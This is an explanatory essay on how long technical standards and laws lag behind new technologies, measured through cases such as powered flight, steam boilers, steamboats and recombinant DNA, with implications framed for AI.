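# How Long Standards and Rules Lag Behind New Technology, and What That Implies for AI

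## What the lag is and how to measure it

Laws and technical standards for a new technology usually come years after the technology itself. The Wright brothers flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903, but the United States had no federal regulator for civil flying until 1926. Scholars have argued about this delay for decades, and artificial intelligence has revived the argument, because people use AI systems every day while legislators and committees are still writing the rules and standards for them.

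Fewer people have tried to measure the lag. *Regulatory lags for New Technology*, a set of notes from 2013, reports that almost all the research concerns industries that were already heavily regulated, such as insurance and utilities. The notes also distinguish regulatory delay, the time a usable technology spends waiting for permission, as a new drug does, from regulatory lag, the time a technology spends in use before anyone regulates it.

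The lag is the time between a technical event and the standard or rule that covers it, and a figure for the lag means very little without the dates of both.

### Standards and binding rules

A standard is a published technical document that sets out, for example, how to test a battery or what a safety helmet must withstand. The entry *standard* (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012), compliance with a standard "is not compulsory". The regulation names three international standards bodies: the IEC, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union. Europe has three of its own, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and most countries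 have a national one.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or order that the state can enforce. Legislatures pass statutes, and ministers and agencies issue regulations and orders under powers that statutes give them. Anyone who broke Britain's first full set of flying rules, the *Air Navigation Regulations, 1919* (The Edinburgh Gazette, 1919), faced up to six months in prison, a fine of up to £200, or both.

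Some statutes and contracts order people to follow a named standard, which makes it mandatory for them. The European Union usually uses standards less directly, through harmonised standards, which are European standards written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The law states what a product must achieve, and the standard supplies a technical way of achieving it. Under the 2012 regulation, the Commission sends CEN, CENELEC or ETSI a request that sets the required content and a deadline. The standards body has one month to accept or decline. If it accepts, its committees write the text, and the Commission and the body check the result against the request. If the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

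Once the Official Journal publishes the reference to a harmonised standard, a firm that follows the standard can claim a presumption of conformity, according to EEMUA's glossary entry *harmonised standard*. This means the authorities assume that the firm's product meets the requirements the standard covers. A firm may take another route, but it then has to show that its product meets those requirements. A harmonised standard has at least three dates (request, adoption and listing), and a lag measured only to adoption leaves out the wait for listing, which matters most to the firm.

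The Commission has been consulting on a revision of the regulation. In its reply, KAN (2025), a German commission on occupational safety and standardisation, defended the clear line between making law and writing technical standards.

### Start dates, end dates and stages

The lag can start at the first scientific paper, the patent, the first working device, the first product on sale, mass use, or the first recorded harm. It can end at the first standard, the first binding rule on any aspect of the technology, the first comprehensive law, or the first enforcement. These six starting points and four endpoints give 24 possible lags for one technology in one country.

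The measured lag can vary greatly with the events chosen as its start and end. According to the 2013 notes, high-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell shares in fractions of a second, became possible in 1998. On 6 May 2010 American share prices collapsed and recovered within the day, and on 10 June the US Securities and Exchange Commission published rules that halt trading in a share whose price moves too fast. The lag is 35 days from the crash and about twelve years from the first feasible use. The notes do not count the trading halts as serious regulation, and list the lag as "more than five years" and still running.

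The correct pair of dates depends on what the figure is for. A measure of how long the public went unprotected should start from mass use or the first harm. For a measure of how much warning legislators had, the paper or the patent makes more sense as a starting point. Patents, papers, product launches and test scores can also serve as leading indicators, meaning measurable signs that change before the standard or rule does.

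The lag has three stages. Waiting time ends when somebody formally starts to write a standard or rule. Writing time runs from then until publication or adoption, and application time runs from adoption until the duties apply. Separating them is useful because they have different causes. A long waiting time may mean that nobody with the power to act saw a problem. A long writing time suggests slow procedures or disagreement, and legislators often choose a long application time to let firms prepare.

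The lag described so far is the calendar lag, measured in months or years. The relative lag is the calendar lag divided by the time the technology takes to advance by a fixed amount. If a rule takes four years and the technology doubles in performance every two years, the relative lag is two doublings. If performance doubles every six months, the relative lag is eight doublings. A committee that works as fast as its predecessors can therefore still fall further behind if the technology is advancing faster.

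### Powered flight

Aviation is a good practice case because its dates are well documented. The Wright brothers applied for their patent on 23 March 1903 and received it on 22 May 1906, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wilbur and Orville Wright*. Their first flight, on 17 December 1903, covered 40 yards in 12 seconds, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Flying Machines*. The patent therefore came nine months before the first flight or more than two years after it, depending on whether one uses the application or the grant date. The U.S. Air Force's *First Fatality in a Powered Aircraft* dates the first death to 17 September 1908, when a Wright machine crashed at a demonstration in Virginia and killed Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. The first scheduled airline service opened across Tampa Bay in Florida on 1 January 1914, according to the RAF Museum's *World Aviation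 in 1914*.

The end dates are harder to choose. Britain's Aerial Navigation Act became law on 2 June 1911, but its text, reprinted with the *Draft of a Bill to Amend the Aerial Navigation Act, 1911*, only let a minister close areas to aircraft to protect the public from danger. Three days earlier, Winston Churchill had told the Commons that the bill was meant to guard fortified places and prevent "flying over the heads of very large public concourses" (Hansard, 1911). The wording covered the crowds but not the forts, so the amending bill of 1913 had to add national defence. Comprehensive rules arrived with the regulations of 30 April 1919, which required registration of aircraft, licences for pilots and airworthiness certificates for passenger planes. If the end date must be a full statute, it is the Air Navigation Act of 1920, which gave power to make orders for carrying out the Paris Convention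 of October 1919, according to later regulations in the Irish Statute Book (1930).

Soviet Russia's first air law was a decree of 17 January 1921, according to the Presidential Library's *The first legislative act in the field of the Russian air law*. It required pilots to have a certificate and banned carrying a camera, a radio or homing pigeons on board without special permission.

President Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying today, traces its origins to that Act.

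The table gives the lag in years for each pair of dates.

| Clock starts at | Britain, first Act (June 1911) | Britain, full regulations (April 1919) | Soviet Russia, decree (January 1921) | United States, Act (May 1926) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First powered flight (December 1903) | 7.5 | 15.4 | 17.1 | 22.4 |
| Wright patent granted (May 1906) | 5.0 | 12.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |
| First death (September 1908) | 2.7 | 10.6 | 12.3 | 17.7 |
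| First scheduled airline (January 1914) | −2.6 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 12.4 |

The lag for powered flight ranges from 22 years to below zero. The first flight, the first death and the first scheduled airline all took place in the United States, which has the longest lag in every row. Being first with a technology evidently did not make a country first to regulate it. New Zealand had none of those events, but its *Aviation Act 1918* made it an offence to fly without a certificate, a year before Britain's full regulations.

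Measuring from local start dates changes the lag again. Eliseev (2023), in *The establishment of domestic civil aviation*, dates the first Soviet civil air service to 1 May 1921, between Moscow and Kharkov. The decree came more than three months earlier, so the Soviet lag is negative by this measure. Eliseev also reports that Catherine II banned balloon flights, with a fine of 20 roubles, some time after the first balloon demonstration in St Petersburg in December 1783. She had heard of a balloon catching fire in Paris. The British regulations of 1919 defined "aircraft" to include balloons and even kites, and by that definition Russia had an aviation rule more than a century before the aeroplane existed.

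The three stages are harder to date than the total lag. British officials drafted a full air navigation bill in 1910, but Parliament found no time for it. If writing began with that draft, Britain waited about six or seven years and then spent nine years writing, a period that included the First World War. If writing began only with the work on the 1919 regulations, nearly all of the lag was waiting time. Application is easier to date. The Soviet decree took effect on 1 March 1921, 43 days after its adoption, although the orders with detailed rules on licences and airworthiness followed only in 1922. In the United States, the first regulations under the Act appeared on 31 December 1926, seven months after Coolidge signed it, and the first pilot's licence was issued on 6 April 1927.

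### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and standards meant to govern it. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011) devoted a volume to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In his chapter, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, Marchant (2011) argued that technology is accelerating while legislation is gridlocked, regulation has ossified and courts are slow. He expected some problems to fall under obsolete rules and others to escape meaningful oversight. In the volume's introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy to explain how a rule becomes obsolete. Its drafters describe current practice, which then changes until their wording no longer covers it. The pacing problem combines two claims, that a gap exists and that it is widening. A single lag,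 however well dated, is evidence only about the first, and testing the second requires many lags measured in the same way. Not everyone regards the gap as a problem. The Technology Liberation Front, an American blog hostile to technology regulation, notes that the writer Larry Downes treated it as closer to a benefit.

The Collingridge dilemma comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "[w]hen change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", but by the time a technology's effects are known, it is hard to change. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, explains that the knowledge comes late because a young technology is still changing, and its effects show only once people build it into products, deploy it widely and come to depend on it. The Technology Liberation Front regards the dilemma as little more than a restatement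 of the pacing problem, with early control as the implied cure. But the dilemma seems to be as much a warning to people who regulate early, since a shorter lag gives them more control but less knowledge of what the rule needs to address.

### Technologies that have no rule yet

Comparisons of old and recent lags are subject to censoring, the bias that arises when cases with no rule yet are left out. In a hypothetical example, three technologies appeared in 1990 and got their first binding rule after 4, 10 and 16 years. Three more appeared in 2018 and will get theirs after the same intervals, in 2022, 2028 and 2034. At the end of 2026, the average lag of the finished cases is ten years for the 1990 group but four years for the 2018 group, because only the 2022 rule exists. The lag appears to have fallen by more than half, although it is the same in both groups.

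Keeping the unfinished cases and recording them as "more than eight years" fixes this. We can then compare the share of each group that had a rule within eight years of appearing, which is one in three for both. The 2013 notes keep an unfinished case informally when they list self-driving cars at "more than six years" instead of dropping them. A list compiled from the statute book has a similar problem, because it omits technologies that never got a rule of their own.

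### Why a lag is not in itself a failure

Ordinary law can apply to a technology even during a long lag. The British regulations of 1919 left intact people's rights and remedies for injury or damage caused by an aircraft. Those remedies came from ordinary law, which had applied to aeroplanes all along. Before 1919, the law lacked preventive measures, such as checks on the pilot and the machine before a flight.

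Short lags can be bad too. Catherine's ban on balloons came quickly and stopped people from flying them. Waiting can also produce a better rule, as the Collingridge dilemma implies. Calling a lag a failure requires evidence of harm during the interval and some reason to think an earlier rule would have prevented it. The industry can be harmed as well as the public. According to the FAA, American aviation leaders urged the passage of the 1926 Act because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its commercial potential without federal action.

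## From patents, papers and products to standards

A single technology such as powered flight cannot show which lag is typical, but a large sample can, at least for the time from patent to standard. *Innovation, Technology Standardization and the Value of the Firm* (Bergeaud, Schmidt and Zago, 2026) contains the largest measurement of that time. On average, a related standard appears 10.1 years after the patent. The three economists, who work at HEC Paris and the Banque de France, measured the lag as a by-product of studying whether a firm gains value when a standard takes up technology the firm has already patented, which required dates for both documents.

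### Matching patents with standards

Few standards name the patents behind them. In telecommunications, firms declare "standard-essential" patents, which nobody can avoid using when following the standard. Such declarations are unusual in most other fields, and firms declare some patents that are not essential and omit some that are. Bergeaud and his co-authors therefore compared words. They had set out the method in an earlier paper on the same data, *Patents that Match your Standards* (2023):

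1. They took about 640,000 standards from Perinorm, a subscription catalogue whose staff tag each standard with keywords. An Austrian standard for nickel alloy wire used to join aircraft parts, for example, has the tags "air transport", "brazing alloys" and "wires", among others. They merged national copies of the same standard, kept the earliest date and ignored later editions.
2. They took the abstracts of 21.5 million patents filed from 1980 to 2010, counting only the first application for each invention.
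3. They cut words back to their stems, so that "compute" and "computer" both became "comput". They also joined neighbouring words into phrases of up to three, because "air conditioning" means something that "air" and "conditioning" do not mean separately.
4. They threw out any phrase that appeared in more than one in 1,000 standards or one in 5,000 patents.
5. They scored every patent and standard that shared a phrase. This gave more than 1.6 billion pairs, too many to process, so they kept the 100 million with the highest scores.
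6. They dropped the pairs in which the standard was older than the patent.

The score for a pair is

score = m × Σ ( f^(s/2) × w )

where m is the number of different phrases the two documents share, and the sum runs over those phrases. For each phrase, f is its share of all the phrases in the patent's abstract, s is the number of words in it, and w is a weight that rises with its rarity among standards. A pair scores highly if it shares many phrases that few other standards use.

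About 46 million dated pairs of patents and standards remained. The median lag was 8 years. A quarter of the pairs had a lag of 4 years or less, a quarter had a lag of 15 years or more, and one in twenty had a lag of at least 26 years. These very long lags make the average higher than the median. About half of the patents matched no standard, according to Bergeaud and colleagues.

Suppose inventors file 1,000 patents on a new technique in 2020, and half of them eventually match one standard each. If the lags follow the measured distribution, 125 patents have a matching standard by 2024, 250 by 2028, 375 by 2035 and 475 by 2046. In 2028, 750 patents still have no standard, and 500 of those never will. A count at the end of 2026 would include only the standards that took six years or less, so censoring affects patents too.

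### How far to trust the ten years

A patent and a standard can share words even if the committee never used the invention. A patent on nickel alloy wire for repairing kitchen equipment would share several phrases with the Austrian aircraft standard but be unrelated to it. Bergeaud and colleagues do not claim that matched patents are essential to the standard, but they did check that the matches identify important patents. Investors value a patent with at least one match 4.7% to 8.1% more highly than a comparable patent without one, later patents cite it more, and its owner is more likely to renew it. This is good evidence that the score finds important patents, but weaker evidence that the matched standard was based on them.

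As printed, the formula gives longer phrases less weight, because a fraction shrinks when its exponent grows. A phrase that makes up 1% of an abstract contributes a factor of 0.1 if it is one word long and 0.001 if it is three. The exponent was meant to give longer phrases more weight, since "screw thread" is more informative than "screw". Removing it barely changed the paper's results on firm value, but that check did not cover the lag.

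A larger problem is that the data cannot include long lags for later patents. The longest lag is 38 years and the earliest patents date from 1980, so the standards must run to 2018. A patent from 1980 could therefore have a recorded lag of up to 38 years, but a patent from 2010 could have one of no more than eight.

The measured average lag of 10.1 years probably reflects, to a large degree, the period the data cover, because random matching would produce an average not much higher. If each patent were paired at random with standards published in the same year or later, the average lag would be about 13 years and the median 12. This assumes that inventors filed the same number of patents every year from 1980 to 2010 and that committees published the same number of standards every year until 2018. If filings instead grew by 5% a year, the average would be about 11.

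The average also leaves out patents without a match, and it is unclear how many there are. In the 2026 paper, half of patents have no match. In the 2023 paper, at least three quarters have none, and the counts in its table of descriptive statistics imply a figure near 89%. The two papers may describe different samples. Keeping only the 100 million strongest pairs also raises the share, since a patent with only weaker matches counts as having none. If nine in ten patents have no match, only 50 of the 1,000 patents in the burst would have a matching standard by 2028.

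The patents that do match vary widely in how many standards they match. The 10.1-year figure is an average over patent-standard pairs, so a patent that matches 70 standards counts 70 times. The percentiles in the 2023 paper imply that 5% of these patents account for at least two thirds of the pairs. A few patents with widely used vocabulary therefore strongly influence the average.

The start of the lag is uncertain. In the text of the 2026 paper, the lag runs from the filing of the patent application, but in the note to its table it runs from the grant. The 2023 paper has the same figures and counts from filing, so filing is probably right. The choice can matter, since the Wright brothers waited more than three years between filing and grant. For the listed companies in their sample, Bergeaud and colleagues also give an average lag of 42 quarters, or about ten and a half years, from grant.

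Ten years is therefore a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate of the time between an invention and a standard on the same subject, when one follows, but it's a poor forecast for any single technology.

### From scientific papers to patents

Papers might give an earlier warning than patents, because much research is published before anyone patents a use for it. *Basic research takes an average of 3.7 years to be cited* (Science|Business, 2023) reports how long this took for projects backed by the European Research Council, which funds basic research for the EU. Their papers were first cited in a patent application after an average of 3.7 years, and some took 10 or 12 years. The council's report covered 6,671 projects funded between 2007 and 2016, and patents had cited work from 40% of them.

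That average is probably too low. A project funded in 2016 had about six years to produce a paper and have a patent cite it, so the council's count missed the slowest cases.

Other measurements give much longer times. *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023) covers four leading venues for research on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers. The papers that patents cite from these venues are 10.5 years old on average. Their median age rose from about 5 years in 1989 to between 10 and 15 in 2014. Some of that rise is expected, because a young field has no old papers to cite. But the newest paper that each patent cites has also become older, from under 5 years to around 10, which is harder to explain this way. As with Bergeaud's data, the start and end dates are unclear. For example, the lag ends at the patent's issue date in one sentence and at its filing date in another.

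The two figures measure different things. The council started from papers and looked forward to the patents that cited them, while the human-computer interaction figure comes from starting with patents and looking back at everything they cite, including classics. Looking forward gives shorter times when the data stop soon after publication, and looking back gives longer times when a field has a long history.

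The time also depends on the kind of research. In medicine, clinical papers receive their first patent citation after 10.5 years, according to *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020). Basic research and unusually novel papers receive theirs sooner, even though other scientists tend to be slow to recognise novel work. Ke (2018), in *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research*, followed 919,000 biomedical papers and found that, for most of them, patent citations came a median of six years after citations from other papers. *Linking Science and Industry* (2025) reports that fast-changing sectors draw on newer science than established sectors do.

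The average lags of 3.7 years from paper to patent and 10.1 years from patent to standard cannot be added to give a total of about 14 years, because they come from different samples. The papers came from European basic research after 2007, and the patents came from all over the world between 1980 and 2010. Both averages also exclude the majority of the projects and at least half of the patents, because these never reached the next step.

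### Papers that standards cite

Some standards list scientific papers in their bibliographies, so the time from science to standard can be measured directly from the publication dates. These citations are better evidence than shared keywords, because the committee chose to cite the paper. But only about a quarter of ISO standards cite any scientific paper. Standards for nanotechnology and medical equipment cite many, while those for road vehicles, packaging and textiles cite almost none, often because they set conventions, such as the size of a box, that no experiment could settle.

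Standards in the natural sciences, health, food technology and environmental protection cite relatively recent papers, which suggests a short path from research to standard. Standards for glass, paper, construction materials and petroleum cite fewer and older papers. A single figure for the lag from paper to standard would hide this difference. According to Blind and Kromer, research is most important for standards on measurement and testing, followed closely by quality and environmental standards.

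A high citation count is an early sign that a standard may cite a paper. Neuhäusler and Blind (2026), in *The impact of ISO standards on the diffusion of scientific knowledge*, compared 6,754 papers cited in ISO standards with a control group ten times as large. Committees tended to pick papers that scientists were already citing heavily. Being cited in a standard then raised a paper's citations further, especially if it had few before, but this effect was smaller than the selection effect.

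Even so, ISO has no formal process for searching the literature, and most papers cited in its standards got in because an author or co-author helped write the standard. If a field's scientists stay away from the committees, its standards may cite none of its research, even when that research is excellent.

In biotechnology, the measured lag depends on which documents count as standards. Raven and Blind (2017) wrote in *The characteristics and impacts of scientific publications in biotechnology research* that ISO and similar bodies had published no international standards for the field. But researchers had built their own. BioSharing, an online platform launched in 2009, listed 518 standards by May 2013, most of them agreed vocabularies. Anyone counting only ISO standards would have concluded that the lag had not ended, although laboratories were already following shared rules. Only 95 of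 the 518 standards were linked to a scientific paper, so a search through papers would have missed most of them.

European standards have been harder to study than ISO's because their bibliographies were less accessible. During 2024, CEN and CENELEC worked on opening the bibliographies of the standards they write themselves, according to their *Scientific References in Standards*. Once these are open, researchers should be able to repeat the ISO counts for Europe.

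### Products on sale

A product launch is more visible than a patent, but a product has several possible starting dates. Its invention, first sale and sales takeoff can be many years apart. Agarwal and Bayus (2002), in *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, studied these intervals for consumer and industrial products launched in the United States over about 150 years. They found that the arrival of new firms explained the timing of takeoff better than falling prices, the usual explanation. The first version of a product is usually crude, so few people buy it. Sales climb after competitors enter and improve it.

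This suggests counting the firms that enter a market, because their number tends to rise before sales do. Standards may appear at around the same time, since manufacturers whose parts must fit together need to agree on dimensions and tests that a single manufacturer could set alone. The study did not date standards, however, so this link is a plausible guess.

The first sale is an unreliable sign on its own, since the first scheduled airline opened after Britain's first flying Act but long before America's. New products also usually enter markets that already have standards and rules, and *The Effect of Pre-existing Standards and Regulations on the Development and Diffusion of Radically New Innovations* (Ortt and Egyedi, 2014) examines how these affect them. A product that fits existing standards, such as an appliance with an ordinary plug, can spread without waiting for new ones, so its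 lag for basic safety could be zero. A product that existing rules did not foresee may be unable to reach the market until somebody changes them, so the old rules may be the reason it launched late. Measuring only from the product's launch to the first new standard misses both effects.

### Do the signs predict anything?

Patents, papers and products usually come before the standards that concern them. But coming first doesn't necessarily make them useful for predicting standards, and for patents even the order is in doubt. Across all the pairs of patents and standards that Bergeaud and colleagues first matched, the standard was older than the patent by 2.6 years on average. They then removed the pairs in which the standard was older. These made up just over half of the total, and in them the standard was older by about 15 years on average. The period covered exaggerates this, because the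 data include standards from 1960 to 2018, which leaves more room for older standards than for newer ones. Bergeaud and colleagues suggest that standards prompt inventions. Once everyone knows what a connector looks like, it becomes worthwhile to develop products that use it. A burst of patents may therefore be a response to an existing standard as easily as a sign of a coming one.

Some patents precede a standard because firms time them to get their techniques included in it. In *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2015) studied firms that help to write mobile telephone standards. Many apply for patents of low technical merit just before a committee meeting, then send the inventors to negotiate the patented technique into the standard. The firm can then charge everyone who follows the standard. A surge of such patents is a strong sign that a standard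 is coming, but it is almost useless for predicting whether work on one will begin, because a committee is already writing it.

Bergeaud and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using only patents filed at least a year before the standard. But committees often take longer than a year to write a standard, so many patents filed during the writing remain. At least one pair in twenty in their table of lags still has a lag of zero, meaning the patent and the standard date from the same year.

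Share prices offer another test of whether patents give clear notice of coming standards. Investors have money at stake and can read patents, so if the notice were clear, prices should move early. Bergeaud and colleagues found that investors revised their expectations about a firm's earnings only when the content of the standard became public. This suggests that a patent portfolio alone is not enough to predict what a standard will contain or when it will appear, though investors may not have been looking, since few of them follow technical committees.

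In some industries, new technology may never lead to a standard. Including a patented technique in a standard raised manufacturers' long-run value but made no significant difference to high-tech companies' long-run book value. One explanation that Bergeaud and colleagues offer is that technology in high-tech industries spreads very fast without needing a standard. Patents could then accumulate for years without leading to one, and a forecaster who applied the ten-year average would wrongly expect a standard.

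A proper test of prediction would have to include such failures. It would take a list of technologies from a past date, say 2005, rank them by growth in patents, papers or new firms, and compare the shares of fast-growing and other technologies that had a standard by 2015. If 60% of the fast-growing technologies had one and 55% of the others did, growth would be nearly useless as a predictor, even though it came before the standard in every successful case. None of the measurements above does this. Most start from documents already linked to a standard or a patent and look back, so they can date the lag but cannot show how often the same sign appeared and no standard followed.

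*Mediating and catalysing innovation* (Featherston, Ho, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2016) proposes a framework for anticipating the standards that an emerging technology will need. It uses a form of roadmapping rather than extrapolating from counts. Experts lay out the technology's expected development over time and mark where it will need standards and of what kind. Early on, it might need agreed terms and ways of measuring, so that laboratories can compare results. Rules for connecting parts may matter only when several firms sell them. A committee can learn more about what to write from such a roadmap than from any patent count. However, the method depends on the experts' judgement, and they can only plan for a technology whose path they can roughly foresee.

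## What past technologies waited for before rules came

Counts of patents and papers give an average lag, but the histories of single technologies better explain why people finally started to write rules. The table covers eight technologies, with factory boilers in three countries because those histories differ so much. The last column gives the years to the first binding rule, counted first from the working device and then from first sale or wide use. A minus sign means the rule came first, and a dash means there is no clear date.

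| Technology and country | First working device | First sale or wide use | First standard | First binding rule | First comprehensive law | Lag in years (device / sale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboats, US | 1787 | 1807 | — | 1826 (Alabama) | 1852 | 39 / 19 |
| Factory boilers, France | c. 1800 | c. 1815 | 1823 | 1823 | 1828 | 23 / 8 |
| Factory boilers, Britain | c. 1800 | 1840s | — | 1882 (inquiries only) | 1902 | 82 / c. 40 |
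| Factory boilers, US | c. 1800 | — | 1884 (testing) | 1908 (Massachusetts) | — | 108 / — |
| Cars, US | 1885 | 1896 | — | 1901 (Connecticut) | 1966 | 16 / 5 |
| Nuclear energy, US | 1942 | 1957 | — | 1946 | 1954 | 4 / −11 |
| Recombinant DNA, US | 1972 | 1982 | 1976 | 1976 (grant terms) | none | 4 / −6 |
| High-frequency trading, US | 1998 | 2005 | — | 2010 | none by 2013 | 12 / 5 |
| Self-driving cars, US | 2005 | 2018 | 2014 | 2011 (Nevada) | none by 2013 | 6 / −7 |
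| Quantum-resistant encryption, US | 1994 (paper) | — | 2024 | 2022 (inventories) | — | 28 / — |

Several dates in the table are debatable. *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, by Gross, Hanna and colleagues, dates the car to 1885 and nuclear power to 1941, but the first reactor didn't run until December 1942. Its intervals imply that the car reached the American market in 1908, the year of Ford's Model T, but the Duryea company was selling cars in 1896. It also dates widespread use of the car to 1954. By its dates, America's comprehensive car safety law came 81 years after the car was invented but only 12 years after it was widely used.

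The first binding rule often covered very little. Connecticut's 1901 law set a speed limit for cars but did not regulate their design. Alabama's steamboat inspections applied only to travel within the state, and similar laws in other states were "virtually ineffective", according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Comprehensive rules came 26 years after the first rule for steamboats and 65 years after it for cars.

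### Steam boilers and steamboats

Eighteenth-century steam engines rarely ran above 10 pounds per square inch, and their boilers seldom burst. From about 1800, Richard Trevithick and other engineers used pressures above 30 pounds, which saved coal but was far more dangerous. Many owners did not understand their equipment. Some put bricks on the safety valve to raise the pressure, and one factory inspector knew of a 12-year-old in sole charge of boilers beneath four storeys of workers. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives 3 recorded deaths from boilers on land in the first decade of the century, 209 in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and more engines explain part of the rise, but between about 1840 and 1869 deaths grew faster than horsepower.

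France regulated boilers in 1823, before any had caused an accident there. In *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, Fressoz traces the rule to a quarrel among wealthy Parisians. Industrialists wanted steam engines and gasworks in the city, and their neighbours feared explosions and falling property values. The interior minister, who had heard of explosions in England and the United States, first banned high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists and experts protested, so the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a technical compromise. The Academy's commission proposed a safety valve out of the workers' reach and metal plates that would melt if the boiler grew too hot. Mining engineers then inspected every boiler once a year.

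In 1828 an official circular fixed the thickness of the boiler wall by a formula:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across working at five atmospheres needed walls at least 10.2 millimetres thick. Fressoz believes this was the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object.

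Britain faced the problem of boiler explosions first but took far longer to make rules. In 1817 it rejected a bill on steamboat boilers. By then it had thousands of boilers, so a standard would have either condemned existing equipment or, by exempting it, given its owners an unfair advantage over newcomers. France had only about two hundred steam engines in the early 1820s. British manufacturers also argued that any standard would soon be obsolete and that their own interest in avoiding explosions was enough.

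In 1855 Manchester steam users founded an association to inspect boilers, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection", in the words of its founder, the engineer William Fairbairn. Private members introduced inspection bills in Parliament in 1869 and 1870, but both failed without a debate. A parliamentary committee, chaired by a member of the Manchester association's committee, then rejected compulsory inspection, arguing that it would weaken owners' sense of responsibility. Parliament did not require an inquiry after every boiler explosion until 1882, and Fressoz dates the first regulation of factory boilers to 1902.

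Insurance companies filled much of the gap. They inspected the boilers they insured up to five times a year, and one charged 17 shillings for inspection and only 3 for insurance. According to Fressoz, about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both countries in the 1860s, but the rate for insured British boilers was about 2. Between 1882 and 1892 the rates per 10,000 boilers were 4.9 in Britain, 4.8 in France and 20 in the United States, which had neither national rules nor widespread insurance. By this measure France was no safer than Britain, despite its head start of almost 80 years. Britain's early rates are uncertain, however, because nobody counted its boilers. France had also given up much of its standard in 1865, when a decree abolished the thickness rule and the annual inspection.

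Congress passed its first steamboat safety law only after a series of deadly boiler explosions. In 1824 the *Aetna* exploded in New York harbour and killed 13 people, and a bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed in the House. In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 near Memphis. Congress again passed no law, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry and disproved several popular theories, including the belief that water inside a boiler decomposed into explosive hydrogen. In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people, and Congress passed the safety law that year.

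The 1838 steamboat law required two inspections a year but gave no criteria for them, and inspectors lived on the $5 fees that boat owners paid them. The 1852 law required inspectors to test each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch, and had inspectors license engineers and pilots. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the law passed. That count looks high, because the death rates and traffic figures in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) imply about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852.

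Langlois and colleagues also tested whether the laws worked. They related explosions per million person-miles to time, the age of the fleet and crowding, with a marker for the years after each Act. Only the 1852 marker was ever significant. From 1853 to 1860 the explosion rate averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. This is decent evidence that the 1852 law worked, but travel had been getting safer since the 1820s without effective rules, and better pumps and water gauges spread at about the same time as the law. When the economists moved the marker to 1854 or 1856, it still showed a significant, though weaker, drop, so the law's effect cannot be separated from that of everything else that changed in the early 1850s.

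Rules for factory boilers in the United States took the longest to arrive. On 10 March 1905, an old backup boiler at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot through three floors and the roof. The explosion and fire killed 58 people and injured 117. Massachusetts set up a five-man board, which published its boiler rules in 1908. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers formed a committee in 1911 and published its Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code in 1915, according to its *140 Years and Counting*. Most states and Canadian provinces later wrote that code into law.

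### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA at chosen sites with enzymes and splice pieces from different organisms together. According to *A tribute to Dr. Paul Berg* (Lukiw, 2023), Berg's laboratory at Stanford reported the first such molecule in late 1972. Berg had joined bacterial DNA to a monkey virus that could cause tumours. Many of the planned experiments used *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and researchers feared they might create a new infection.

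Scientists had begun to worry about recombinant DNA before the first work on it was finished. Berg lectured on the work in Sicily in the summer of 1971, and *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes about eighty people arguing over the hazards until midnight. In June 1973 an American conference on nucleic acids voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks. A year later, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg and his colleagues published a letter calling for a voluntary halt to experiments that gave bacteria resistance genes they did not already have, or that linked animal-virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and exchange.

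The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, set up an advisory committee in October 1974. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and recommended that work resume under containment matched to the supposed risk of each experiment. The NIH committee turned the meeting's report into guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Its first draft drew many letters, most of which called it too lax. NIH released the final guidelines on 23 June 1976, and they applied to its laboratories and grantees from that day (NIH, 1976). They set four levels of laboratory, from an ordinary bench to rooms with airlocks and protective clothing.

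The rules came about three and a half years after Berg's paper and three years after the 1973 conference. About two years passed before anyone began writing them, the writing took 20 months, and they applied immediately.

The guidelines were a technical document, and on their own they bound only scientists whose grants required compliance. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* reports that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their own powers to make the few private laboratories comply. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff objected that the agency that paid for the research should not also regulate it.

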